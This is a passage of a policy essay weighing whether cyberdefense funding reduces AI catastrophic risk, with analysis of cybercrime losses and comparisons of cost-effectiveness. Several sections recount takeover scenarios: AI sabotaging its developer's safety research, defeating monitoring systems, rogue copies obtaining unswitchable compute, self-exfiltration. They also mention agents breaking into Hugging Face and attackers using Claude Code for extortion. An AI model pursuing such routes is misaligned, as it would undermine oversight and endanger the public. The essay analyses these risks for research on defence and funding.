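The case for gradual disempowerment is mostly theoretical. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite enormous changes in technology. They expect AI to be different because it could compete with people at almost every kind of mental work, leaving displaced workers with few jobs to move into. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for important work, people would keep some bargaining power. These doubts make gradual disempowerment less likely, but they don't make software security any more useful for preventing it.

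### Do most takeover stories still need hacking somewhere?

A supporter of cyberdefense could reply that real events won't follow such separate routes, and that most detailed AI takeover scenarios include hacking at some point. If so, secure software might prevent a takeover even when its last step is an attack with a biological weapon. *AI 2027* is a good test of this argument because it is unusually specific. The table divides the ending in which nearly everyone dies into ten main steps.

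| Step in *AI 2027* | Does it need hacking? |
|---|---|
| Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, an earlier model | Yes, along with an insider's login |
| Training gives Agent-4 goals that its developer didn't intend | No |
| The developer relies on Agent-4 for research and cybersecurity | No |
| Agent-4 sabotages safety research | No |
| An oversight committee learns of the warning signs and keeps using Agent-4 | No |
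| Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve it | No |
| Agent-5 defeats the monitoring system | Possibly, though it helped design the system |
| Agent-5 wins officials' trust, and the military deploys it | No |
| American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, which builds factories with official permission | No |
| The successor releases biological weapons | No |

Only one of the ten steps, the theft, clearly needs hacking, but it may matter disproportionately. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and the main argument for continuing is that China is just two months behind. Without the stolen model, China might have been further behind, and two changed votes would have reversed the decision. Still, flawless software might not have prevented the theft, because in the detailed account in *AI 2027* the thieves use an insider's administrator login and extract encryption keys through a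 hardware side channel.

Hacking appears more often in Forethought's five short stories of successful coups. Three include it, but only one clearly depends on it. In that story, a president hacks the military's robots and uses them to impose martial law. In another, officers hack an AI adviser so that it tells soldiers the coup already has wide support, but someone who had made the adviser secretly loyal could do the same without hacking. In the third, a head of state stages a cyberattack and blames a foreign power to justify emergency powers, but a different crisis might work just as well.

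An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily require superintelligence. Because models take far less computing power to run than to train, the machines that trained one human-level AI could run a huge number of copies. If those copies worked together against people, they would need computers that nobody could switch off. They could hire or threaten people to rent servers for them, make a deal with a government, or exploit flaws in a company's systems to hide what they were doing. Hacking would be only one of these options in a world that already uses AI everywhere. If people ran just a few AIs under tight control, a rogue one would have far fewer ways to get its first spare computers, and hacking would matter much more. Cyberdefense therefore protects people best when they are also careful about how much power they give to AI.

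Hacking might also help an AI get control of factories. A 2025 RAND study considered it plausible for AI to cause extinction by secretly producing huge amounts of potent greenhouse gases, but ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads. A Breakthrough Journal essay calls this inconsistent, because an AI that could secretly take over that much industry could presumably build more warheads. Secure factory software would make either plan harder, but it wouldn't stop an AI that already ran the factories with their owners' permission, as in *AI 2027*.

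Many AI takeover scenarios involve hacking, but fewer require it. Without hacking, some would be slower or less likely, and the rest would be almost unchanged.

| Route | Role of hacking | What perfectly secure software would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Useful for getting better models or disabling defences | Almost all of the risk, once open-weight models can help enough |
| Persuasion | Useful for gathering private information | Most of the risk |
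| AI misusing its own access | Useful for exceeding its permissions | Harm that its permissions already allow |
| Coup by people who control AI | Needed for one of four military paths | The other three paths, and conventional coups |
| Gradual loss of influence | Irrelevant, except as a possible final trigger | Nearly all of the risk |

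## How much of the benefit goes to fighting ordinary crime?

Most of the break-ins that general defence prevents would have been ordinary crimes, but only a minority of ordinary cybercrime involves a break-in. Criminals make far more by persuading people to send them money, which even perfectly secure software wouldn't stop. In the United States, probably between 1% and 10% of recorded losses come from crimes that began with someone exploiting a software flaw, so hardening software would prevent much less crime than readers might expect from the headline totals.

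### What Americans report losing

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Each complaint has only one crime type, so we can sort the losses by whether better software would have helped. The last column of the table is our judgement, not an FBI finding.

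| Type of crime | Reported losses | Share of total | Would hardened software help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | 41% | Almost never |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | 15% | Sometimes |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | 10% | Rarely |
| Romance scams and impersonation of officials | $1.73 billion | 8% | Almost never |
| Personal data breaches | $1.31 billion | 6% | Sometimes |
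| Company data breaches, ransomware, other malware and botnets | $0.50 billion | 2% | Often |
| All other losses | $3.50 billion | 17% | Rarely |

Cryptocurrency scams account for $7.2 billion of the investment fraud. A stranger typically makes contact by text message or on a dating app, then recommends an investment site that shows large, fake profits. The victim sends more money, and when they try to withdraw it, the site demands taxes and fees. The victim's phone and bank may work as designed throughout. Investment scams also rank first in Federal Trade Commission figures cited by AARP, at $7.9 billion.

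Some of the costliest scams barely need a computer. In about 725 complaints, victims handed cash or gold to couriers. They lost a total of $312 million, nearly ten times the recorded losses from ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

The four kinds of crime most likely to involve breaking software (company data breaches, ransomware, other malware and botnets) cost $501 million, or 2.4% of the total. This leaves out some other crimes that also involve intrusions. In business email compromise, for example, a criminal may break into a supplier's email account and send the customer new bank details, or just imitate the supplier's address. Adding all losses from business email compromise and personal data breaches raises the share to 23%. That overcounts, because many of those losses came from deception alone.

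### How intruders get in

The FBI categorizes crimes by what criminals did to their victims, which gives little information about how they got in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* provides some of that information, based on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Excluding staff mistakes and misuse, 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, 16% with phishing, 13% with stolen credentials, and 6% with pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story, often over the phone, to win someone's trust.

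For the first time in the report's 19 years, exploited flaws were the most common way in, which seems to strengthen the case for fixing software. But these percentages cover only the first step of an attack. According to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches. Verizon also found that human behaviour played a part in 62%, which means many breaches involve both a technical weakness and a person's mistake.

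Finding more software flaws wouldn't necessarily have prevented the breaches that began with an exploited flaw. Verizon's researchers blame the rise in these breaches mainly on slow patching rather than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's public list of those that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% a year earlier. They had about 50% more of these flaws to deal with, and the median time to finish a repair rose from 32 days to 43.

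Verizon's data covers breaches from late 2024 to late 2025. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered it before the release of Claude Mythos. Exploited flaws may now account for a larger share of breaches, because AI makes it easier to turn a published flaw into an attack.

### How much of the loss could hardened software prevent?

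Combining the two reports gives a rough estimate. If 31% of losses in the four intrusion categories began with a software flaw, then:

**2.4% × 31% = 0.7% of all recorded losses, or about $155 million**

Using the generous count instead:

**23% × 31% = 7% of all recorded losses, or about $1.5 billion**

The calculation assumes that a given share of breaches accounts for the same share of losses, so it could overstate or understate the saving. A single flaw in popular software can expose thousands of companies, so breaches that start with flaws may cost more than average. Hardened software can also stop an intruder who began with a stolen password and needs a flaw to go further. But some criminals who lose their exploits will turn to phishing or fraud, and the money they steal that way reduces the saving.

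Other kinds of work may do more against fraud. The FBI says that Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. That is about as much as victims reported losing in all four intrusion categories combined in 2025. AI could also help by spotting unusual bank transfers or warning people that a new online friend is following a common scam script. These uses would protect people from crime, but they wouldn't make laboratories or power stations harder to hack.

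### What the records leave out

The ransomware figure is certainly too low. The FBI recorded $32 million in losses from 3,611 complaints, or about $9,000 each. The reported losses usually leave out lost business, staff time, damaged equipment and the cost of hiring outside experts. Some victims report no amount, and complaints made directly to FBI field offices aren't included.

Verizon found that 31% of ransomware victims paid, and that the median payment was $139,875. If 31% of the victims who complained to the FBI had each paid that much, ransoms alone would come to about $157 million, almost five times the recorded losses. The FBI's victims may be smaller companies than Verizon's, but even a small company can lose far more than $9,000 from a week without computers.

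If ransomware cost a hundred times the recorded figure, or about $3.2 billion, the generous estimate of losses that begin with a software flaw would rise from 7% to about 10%, and fraud would still account for most losses. Victims also under-report fraud, partly because they feel ashamed, so correcting both figures might not change their shares of the total much.

The count can also miss very large thefts. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. That is three times the combined losses in the four intrusion categories, so those categories can't include the theft. One or two thefts of this size could change any estimate of a year's hacking losses.

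Worldwide totals are even less certain. Lukosiute and colleagues' central estimate of the cost of cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with an interval that extends to $1 trillion, while Cybersecitalia's *Neal Jetton dell'Interpol* cites a European Union estimate of €5.5 trillion. If exploited flaws accounted for 1% to 10% of the $500 billion, they would cost $5 billion to $50 billion a year. That range assumes other countries have the same mix of crimes as the United States, which nobody has shown.

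The FBI's crime types have no category for espionage. A power company that finds a foreign spy in its network may have lost no money, but the intrusion could matter more than a thousand stolen credit cards. Verizon does record motives, and it lists espionage as a full or partial motive for 71% of breaches at utilities, 33% in public administration and 3% in finance. The average across industries, weighted by number of breaches, is roughly 15%.

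If that figure is about right, more than four-fifths of the break-ins that general defence could prevent are committed for money. Most of the rest are ordinary spying, such as stealing trade secrets or government correspondence. Only a small share are likely to be preparation for sabotage or the theft of a dangerous AI model, and Verizon's figures don't count those separately.

### Too many targets and too few ways to get paid

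Criminals could already break into far more places than they do. Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their essay for AI as Normal Technology that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech, and that their main difficulty is turning access into money. If so, making break-ins harder will often remove access that nobody would have used.

The 2016 Uber breach suggests that criminals can have far more targets than they use. Sanabria (2026) explains in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* that two criminals hired a programmer to test leaked passwords automatically, and ended up with more than 100,000 that worked. They sorted the affected companies by the popularity of their websites and picked Uber from the top of the list. When police arrested the two criminals, they had used only one other set of credentials. Securing a thousand of the unused accounts would probably have saved nobody any money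 that year.

The WannaCry attack caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). The difficulty of getting paid is a reason for ordinary criminals to avoid such attacks, but not for a terrorist, a state at war or a rogue AI that wants the damage itself. We can therefore learn little about how a catastrophic attacker would behave from the low-tech criminals Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

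Research on criminal forums also suggests that AI hasn't yet turned most criminals into skilled hackers. CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* describes a Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde study of 97,895 threads started after ChatGPT appeared. Only 1.9% involved AI coding tools. Skilled programmers used them much as they would in an ordinary job, while beginners mostly kept using ready-made scripts. One developer admitted that his well-known criminal chatbot was a marketing exercise.

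Ben Collier, one of the researchers, told industry "don't panic yet", according to LBC's *Cybercriminals struggling to adopt AI in their work, research suggests*. He was more worried about companies adopting badly secured AI systems, which criminals with little skill could attack. The study measured what people discuss on forums, so its findings probably apply more to the average criminal than to a capable group that keeps its methods private. The study came out in March 2026, the month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

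Saxe made a similar claim to ChinaTalk in September, saying that attackers mostly relied on social engineering and known bugs rather than on zero-days found with AI. He concluded that the US government should have let companies release their newest models sooner, because defenders were getting more out of them than attackers were. But he also said that nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI, so his claim is best treated as an informed guess.

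The attempted theft from a bank in Project Glasswing fits Saxe's description, because it relied on deception. Attacks on governments fit it less well. The intruder who used Claude in several Mexican government networks got much further than a typical scammer. In 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to run an extortion campaign against 17 organisations, including government bodies, hospitals and emergency services. The forum researchers found no sign that this had become common, but even rare campaigns on that scale can do serious harm.

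AI may weaken the barrier that Narayanan and Kapoor describe by helping criminals turn access into money through extortion. A criminal with a million stolen files once needed someone to read them. Murphy and Stone expect AI to pick out the most valuable files, along with any passwords that would help the criminal extend the attack. It might then write a ransom demand set to what the victim can afford.

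Verizon's data suggest that, for now, AI mostly helps criminals do familiar things faster. The median attacker Verizon studied used AI for help with 15 known techniques. Fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one earlier example. Neal Jetton, Interpol's cybercrime director, has said that AI expands existing crimes such as scams and phishing rather than creating new ones. Interpol reported in March that AI-assisted fraud can be four and a half times as profitable as traditional fraud. If fraud grows faster than hacking, even perfectly hardened software will prevent a shrinking share of crime.

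### Who gets defensive AI, and who doesn't

Many organisations are what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge", with old software and few or no security staff. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

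Neglecting security has often been a reasonable risk for such companies, because there weren't enough skilled criminals to attack them all. AI increases that risk by making attacks cheaper. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 10% chance of earning $20,000. It earns $2,000 on average, so a criminal whose time and tools would cost $3,000 has no reason to try. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $300, the attack becomes profitable, even though nothing about the company has changed.

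Murphy and Stone also expect that police may find it harder to identify attackers, because an AI can write new malware instead of reusing code that investigators recognise, and can work at any hour without revealing its operator's time zone.

Defensive AI will reach these companies unevenly. Automatic updates from large software makers and cloud providers are probably the biggest benefit that general defence offers them, but they don't cover software that a company wrote for itself fifteen years ago.

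Other AI tools have to fit each organisation's network. Some keep a list of every machine and program in use, and others look for unusual activity. Murphy and Stone think such tools could eventually give defenders a decisive advantage, but someone has to install them, connect them to old systems and pay the running costs.

The Equifax breach shows that money alone isn't enough to keep a company secure. On 6 March 2017, Apache announced a flaw in Struts, a component of one of Equifax's web applications. The US government warned Equifax, and staff began patching immediately, but they missed one old application. Chinese state hackers got in through it on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed 76 days later. Auditors had recommended years earlier that Equifax list all its machines and automate its patching. An AI tool that kept the list up to date might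 have found the forgotten application, but so might the ordinary tools the auditors recommended.

Equifax paid at least $380 million in compensation for its data breach, nearly as much as all the company data-breach losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Even so, companies rarely pay the full cost of a breach, because customers bear much of it when criminals use their stolen details elsewhere. Companies therefore have too little reason to protect themselves, however cheap the tools become. Many spend heavily on security only after an attack, so if a wave of attacks hit thousands of companies at once, they would all compete for the same few security specialists.

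Murphy and Stone use a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe to explain why the gap may persist. In the model, extra investment by both sides helps attackers more when spending is low and defenders more when it is high. A company like Google may already be near the high end, while one that still installs patches by hand may be at the low end. AI could then make the second company less safe for years while making Google safer.

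Even a careful small business can be harmed by weak security at a supplier, such as its payroll company. Verizon found that a third party, such as a software or cloud company, played some part in 48% of breaches, 60% more than the year before. Small and medium-sized businesses suffered about a third of the breaches in Verizon's data, and all of the recorded motives were financial, so helping these businesses would mostly reduce ordinary crime. But Lohn notes that small organisations with little money for security often include providers of critical infrastructure, so some of the same help would also protect water and electricity.

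### A small share can still be large

Crime is so common that preventing it will probably account for most of the measurable benefit of general defence, but we can't infer from this how much the same work reduces catastrophic risk. Suppose a programme that fixes widely used software prevents $9 billion of crime a year and also lowers the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The lower risk of catastrophe is worth $1 billion a year on average, which is only a tenth of the programme's total benefit.

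Now suppose a targeted programme for power companies prevents $100 million of crime and lowers the same chance by 0.05 points, a reduction worth $500 million. More than four-fifths of its benefit comes from reducing catastrophic risk, so it looks much more like safety work, but it reduces that risk only half as much as the first programme does. The better buy also depends on what each programme costs.

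Assuming a larger catastrophe can reverse the shares. If the disaster in the example would cost $100 trillion, the first programme's benefit against it rises to $100 billion a year, and crime becomes less than a tenth of the total. Any dollar figure for human extinction would be arbitrary. Someone who thinks general defence has no effect on that risk can still put the catastrophic share at zero, and the FBI's figures can't disprove that view.

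Crime and larger disasters also overlap. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of petrol across the American South, although the gang said it hadn't meant to cause shortages. Preventing that attack would have counted as crime prevention, but it would also have protected the fuel supply. Jetton warns that some terrorist groups in Africa raise money through online scams, which suggests another overlap, but those scams work by deceiving people, so hardened software would do little to cut off the money.

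## Is it a category error to fund cyberdefense as AI safety?

People who call it a category error are making roughly this argument:

1. Money for AI safety exists to reduce the risk of catastrophe.
2. Cyberdefense mostly reduces ordinary crime.
3. Cyberdefense therefore isn't AI safety, and funding it as AI safety misdirects the money.

The first two statements are broadly true, but the third doesn't follow from them, because something can mostly serve one purpose and still serve another. A hospital's backup generator runs mostly during routine power cuts, but it is also part of the hospital's earthquake preparation. Funding cyberdefense as AI safety would be a category error only if cyberdefense couldn't reduce catastrophic risk at all, and it can do so by stopping a thief from taking a dangerous model.

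The category-error objection is better made as a claim about cost-effectiveness. A dollar spent on general cyberdefence may remove much less catastrophic risk than a dollar spent on the best alternative, and calling both AI safety would make the difference easy to miss. This could be true even if every repaired flaw reduced catastrophic risk slightly. To judge this objection, we need to know how much catastrophic risk the work removes, whether someone else would have paid for it, and whether it also helps attackers.

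### Gooen's objection

The researcher Ozzie Gooen doubts that human hackers using AI will cause more than $1 trillion of damage a year, for more than five years, before AI has transformed the world. He doubts even more strongly that they will cause an existential disaster. He accepts that a few narrow cases might affect existential risk, such as a rogue AI copying itself out of a laboratory, or China using cyberweapons to dominate the United States and then the world. But he thinks people should name those cases individually, because addressing them would take very different work from reducing hacking in general. He fears that influential people worry about the narrow cases, others hear only that "cyber" is dangerous, and the whole community ends up worrying about the wrong thing.

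Gooen says he isn't a specialist and wrote quickly. Most of his reasons concern how much money and talent would go into defence once attacks became serious:

- Technology companies have perhaps $10 trillion of market value to lose if common security measures stop working.
- A company that spends $100 million searching for flaws with AI should generally find everything that an attacker finds with $10 million.
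- Much infrastructure is insecure because few people attack it, so its owners probably have many cheap improvements they could make.
- Most criminals will use AI as soon as they can, rather than saving up for one enormous strike, and defenders will learn from the early attacks.
- Thieves need security too. If anyone could hack online finance, they would struggle to keep what they stole, and intelligence agencies could find them more easily.
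- States have been reluctant to launch attacks on this scale outside wartime.

He also warns against assuming that society will suffer trillions of dollars of damage without responding. He can easily imagine AI-assisted hacking costing $10 billion to $100 billion a year within a few years, but not $10 trillion.

Gooen's $1 trillion forecast is probably right, but by a smaller margin than his confidence suggests. Saxe told ChinaTalk that he thinks cybercrime has grown by about 10% a year. At that rate, losses of $500 billion a year would double in a little over seven years without any help from AI, so the forecast is informative only if it means additional damage. Saxe also offered a rough model in which AI makes criminals three times as productive at breaking into networks, as he thinks it has done for programmers. If losses also tripled, annual losses would rise by $1 trillion. They probably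 wouldn't triple, because most losses come from fraud and criminals already have more access than they can turn into money.

His argument about resources has held up less well. A lot of money went into finding flaws in 2026, mostly from large companies, but repairs still fell behind. A water utility gains little from the market value of technology companies if none of its staff have time to install a patch. Funders are also part of the response Gooen expects, so they can't all treat that response as a reason not to fund cyberdefense.

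His two thresholds also leave out a lot of serious harm. A week-long blackout for 100 million people would meet neither. Donors who want to prevent catastrophes can't ignore such a blackout unless they care only about existential risk.

Gooen's advice to name the narrow cases still holds. Supporters of cyberdefense funding can answer that laboratories use the same software as everyone else, but that is a reason to find out which programs laboratories depend on and fix those first, rather than to fund every kind of security work equally.

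### Securing particular models, or everything?

The 2022 Pragmatic AI Safety post that Hendrycks co-wrote recommends work on cyberdefense but also lists criticisms of it, which he and his co-author don't necessarily share. One, close to Gooen's, is that securing particular models might keep them out of the wrong hands, but "better security in general isn't useful". The critic rejects the argument that better security helps by calming relations between great powers, reasoning that if nuclear weapons aren't much of an existential risk, then a third world war isn't either, so preventing one does little for humanity's long-term survival.

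One reply, from the post's own case for cyberdefense, is that a war could push countries into developing dangerous AI weapons and so raise existential risk, even if humanity was sure to survive the war itself. But nobody knows how often better software would prevent a war, so this reply shows that the benefit is above zero, but not that it is large.

The claim that general cyberdefence "isn't useful" is also too strong, because states use zero-days to steal. RAND points out that a laboratory can cope far better with an attacker who has two zero-days than with one who has 50, and general defence can reduce the number an attacker has. But the critic needs to show only that general security is much less useful per dollar, and RAND's long list of ways to attack a laboratory through its employees, suppliers and buildings supports that.

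In the post, the critic also calls cyberdefense "realpolitik" because it assumes that AI is much less safe in the wrong hands. This objection also applies to laboratory security, since keeping an AI system from thieves would achieve nothing if it were about equally dangerous whoever held it. That is a reasonable worry about loss of control, since a careful company may not know how to align a very capable system either, but it is a poor argument about misuse because a terrorist group would ask a stolen model for things that its developer tries to block.

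The post also recommends exploratory funding for cyberdefense before any large commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI have since run very large trials at their own expense. Their results suggest that donors no longer need to pay to learn whether AI can find flaws, and that a useful experiment now would test how to get more fixes accepted and installed.

### How neglected is cyberdefense?

Extra money usually achieves more in a field with little funding, because earlier funders haven't already paid for the best projects. By this measure, cyberdefense as a whole looks like a poor choice. Lukosiute and colleagues estimated world spending on it at about $100 billion a year. A footnote in the Center for AI Safety essay gives plausible estimates in the low hundreds of billions for security products and services alone, excluding what organisations spend on their own staff.

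AI safety has no comparable total, partly because AI companies rarely publish what they spend on it. The sums that funders announce are tiny by comparison. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that the Alignment Project, a research programme led by the UK AI Security Institute, has just over £27 million for a first round of 60 projects and a second round to follow. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and philanthropists set up in late 2023, had a little over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Even if spending on AI safety, including the companies' own research, came to $1 billion a year, it would be only 1% of the lower estimate for cyberdefense.

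A $10 million grant would increase world spending on cyberdefense by 0.01%, but it would increase the Alignment Project's resources by more than a quarter, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in two ways. First, most security spending protects particular companies, and some public work gets almost none of it. Second, AI safety may soon get much more money. EA Funds, which is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field doesn't have enough organisations to use it well. If so, alignment may be limited by a shortage of good researchers rather than a shortage of money.

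Security has similar shortages. Saxe wants to create an observatory to track how attackers and defenders use AI, and ChinaTalk advertised the job of running it, with an eight-figure budget. Saxe said donors were willing to pay but he couldn't find the right person, who would need to know AI, cybersecurity and statistical forecasting. Another $10 million wouldn't solve that problem quickly.

### What will markets not pay for?

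Companies buy security that protects their own money. They have less reason to buy protection that mostly benefits strangers, so a donor or government is most likely to make a difference by funding that protection.

Thousands of companies may use the same free open-source library, and each can wait for another to pay for its upkeep. In an earlier grant programme, OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for its models to teams that protect open-source software and critical infrastructure. The first recipients included Trail of Bits and Calif, which later worked on Patch the Planet. Credits make it cheaper to find flaws and draft patches, but maintainers' time is scarcer than credits.

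Glasswing's open-source scan had about 4,460 reported flaws without a patch in November 2026. If each flaw needs a week of a skilled engineer's time, and an engineer costs $250,000 for 46 working weeks, clearing the backlog would take about 97 engineer-years and cost about $24 million. Both assumptions are invented, maintainers would still have to review the work, and the scan keeps adding new flaws. Even so, $10 million could make a visible difference to this backlog, which is hard to say of cyberdefense in general.

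AI developers may have too little commercial reason to protect their models from theft, because others bear much of the harm. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion in lost business and cause everyone else $20 billion in expected harm. A measure that lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $10 million to the developer and $210 million to the world. If the measure costs $50 million, the developer has no commercial reason to buy it. Saxe made the same point about AI companies' safety work in general. Companies will pay for some safety because customers won't buy a coding agent that occasionally hacks another company, but he expects that only regulation will make them do the rest.

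This doesn't mean donors should pay a laboratory's security bills, because a rich company might accept the grant and spend its own money on something else. A donor would do better to fund things no single laboratory will build for everyone, such as shared standards, independent inspections or open designs for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Saxe also said that laboratories haven't adopted many protections that researchers have already developed. Where adoption is the obstacle, a law might achieve more than a grant.

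Water systems, electricity providers and local governments have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive quotes a description of state and local governments as among the most targeted and least resourced organisations in the United States. A utility may also be unable to raise prices to fund security, even if its customers would pay a dollar more to avoid losing their water.

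Some useful public work is no organisation's responsibility. For example, the Center for AI Safety essay proposes that defenders scan the whole internet for badly configured machines, as attackers already do. But there is no systematic way to find and notify a machine's owner, and researchers who scan without permission risk legal trouble. A donor could fund the scanning fairly cheaply, but governments would have to settle the legal risk, and somebody would still have to help the owners make repairs.

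### Can the same money help attackers?

A tool that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, so funding one could do net harm. One criticism in Hendrycks' 2022 post is that funders would have to strongly discourage "gain-of-function" work for the field to do any good. The term comes from virology, where some researchers make viruses more dangerous to study them. The equivalent here is building a better automated hacker to test defences. UK AISI does something close to this in its tests of AI hacking, with safeguards switched off, but it keeps the models under its control.

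The Center for AI Safety essay recommends holding back advances in flaw-finding until defenders have used them privately on common software, fixed the flaws they found and installed the patches widely. Anthropic followed the first part of this advice with Mythos Preview. Maintainers and users must still fix the flaws and install the patches, and they may not finish before open-weight models catch up.

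Companies can also restrict who gets a tool. OpenAI's Daybreak programme checks defenders before giving them its cyber models, and requires further approval for the most specialised ones. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. If each had a 0.1% chance a year of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be about 86%. Such a breach would matter less than a theft of weights, because OpenAI can cancel access and not every approved user has the most dangerous models. But it will be hard to keep intruders out of a programme large enough to reach small utilities.

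Donors can avoid much of the dual-use problem by choosing what they fund. Paying an engineer to install patches, test backups or disconnect an old pump controller gives attackers nothing useful. Neither does a proof that an image decoder won't crash. This work also addresses the bottleneck more directly than another system for finding flaws would, so donors concerned about either dual use or cost-effectiveness would mostly choose the same grants.

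### Can a product launch pass as safety work?

In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary gains in AI ability as progress on safety. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability. A company could therefore train a better model for commercial reasons and appear to have made it safer.

Cyberdefense is open to the same criticism. Hendrycks' 2022 post acknowledges that better general models would help with cyberdefense, for example because they can reason better and read longer programs. But it argues that they wouldn't necessarily help with some kinds of alignment work. There was little evidence that honesty improved with general ability by default, and models would probably become more inclined to seek excessive power because doing so would become a more effective strategy. If that is still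 right, AI companies will keep improving their models' ability to find software flaws whether or not anyone funds it as safety. The case for spending scarce safety money on alignment is stronger because commercial progress may not solve it.

OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak commitment of September 2026 is a useful test of the "AI safety" label. It pays for training, technical support and subsidised access to OpenAI's cyber models. OpenAI wants organisations to use the access within six months. It prioritises water and power-grid operators but also includes local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) connects the pledge with the scrutiny OpenAI had faced since its agents broke into Hugging Face.

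The subsidy could be seen as marketing, since it introduces thousands of future customers to a product. It may also cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion, if the company values the access at its normal price rather than at the cost of running the models. The pledge is 133 times as large as the $7.5 million OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project, though neither figure includes the company's own safety research.

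The cynic has less evidence that the pledge is safetywashing. OpenAI presented it as security work to protect essential services, and didn't claim that it would make Astra or any other model safer. Markets serve the chosen recipients badly. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and help, and it reports that teams used this to develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running. The work is worthwhile even if it also wins OpenAI customers.

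The label is misleading when someone adds the $1 billion to a total for "AI safety" and concludes that society is spending plenty on keeping AI under control. Helping a county find a flaw in its billing system does nothing to stop an AI from sabotaging its developer's research. A funder can prevent this confusion by reporting spending on general defence, laboratory security and alignment separately, and by naming the route to catastrophe each grant is meant to block.

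### Where would $10 million remove the most risk?

The four-factor test can compare the options with two small changes. For alignment research, the second factor becomes the share of the route to catastrophe that the research could affect, since that route may not run through software. For every option, the third factor becomes how much $10 million would raise the chance of stopping the catastrophe, because work is already under way in each field.

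Every input in the table is invented. "Catastrophe" means at least $1 trillion of damage or a comparable loss of life within ten years. The route to catastrophe is a different one for each field. For general defence, it is a large attack through hacked software; for laboratory security, misuse of a stolen or altered model; and for alignment, an AI acting against its developer's wishes.

| | General defence | Laboratory security | Alignment research |
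|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the route | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Share the work covers | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Extra chance of stopping it | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Share with no other way | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| **Risk removed, in chances per million** | **0.7** | **10** | **5** |

Laboratory security ranks first here, and general defence ranks last by a wide margin. The third row accounts for most of the difference. It assumes that $10 million improves security more at a handful of laboratories than across all the world's software, which seems plausible given how much the world already spends on security. For alignment, the last row allows for harm from another developer's AI that doesn't use the research.

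The order changes easily, as the next table shows. Each row changes only the assumption it names and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed assumption | General defence | Laboratory security | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | **10** | 5 |
| Only 5% of thieves lack another way, because open-weight models catch up quickly | 0.7 | 2.5 | **5** |
| The laboratory would have spent 80% of the money anyway | 0.7 | 2 | **5** |
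| The probability of the alignment route is 15% | 0.7 | 10 | **15** |
| Developers adopt only a tenth as much alignment research | 0.7 | **10** | 0.5 |
| General defence is 20 times as effective, because it pays for a neglected bottleneck | **14** | 10 | 5 |
| The threshold is a critical incident, with route probabilities of 90%, 4% and 8% | **22** | 20 | 8 |
| The threshold is existential, with route probabilities of 0.02%, 0.5% and 4% | 0.005 | 2.5 | **4** |

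Modest changes in the assumptions reverse the ranking of laboratory security and alignment, so nobody should be confident about which is better. General defence ranks first only if the threshold is lowered to a critical incident, which ordinary hacking has caused before, or if the money is far more effective than typical security spending. A $10 million grant might meet the second condition by paying maintainers of a few programs that laboratories and power companies both use, because even twenty times a very small effect is still small. But the donor would have to choose those programs deliberately, which would make the grant a lot like targeted defence.

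Dual use could also make general defence do more harm than good. In the first table, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.7 in a million. If the same project produced a hacking tool that raised the probability by one in a million, the harm would outweigh the benefit. Paying for installation or proofs avoids this.

These figures exclude ordinary crime. If exploited flaws cost the world $5 billion to $50 billion a year, preventing 0.02% of that would save $1 million to $10 million a year. A $10 million grant might then pay for itself within one to ten years if the effect lasted. That is a respectable return for a government or an insurer, but a donor trying to prevent catastrophe would probably fund something else.

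### What funders do now

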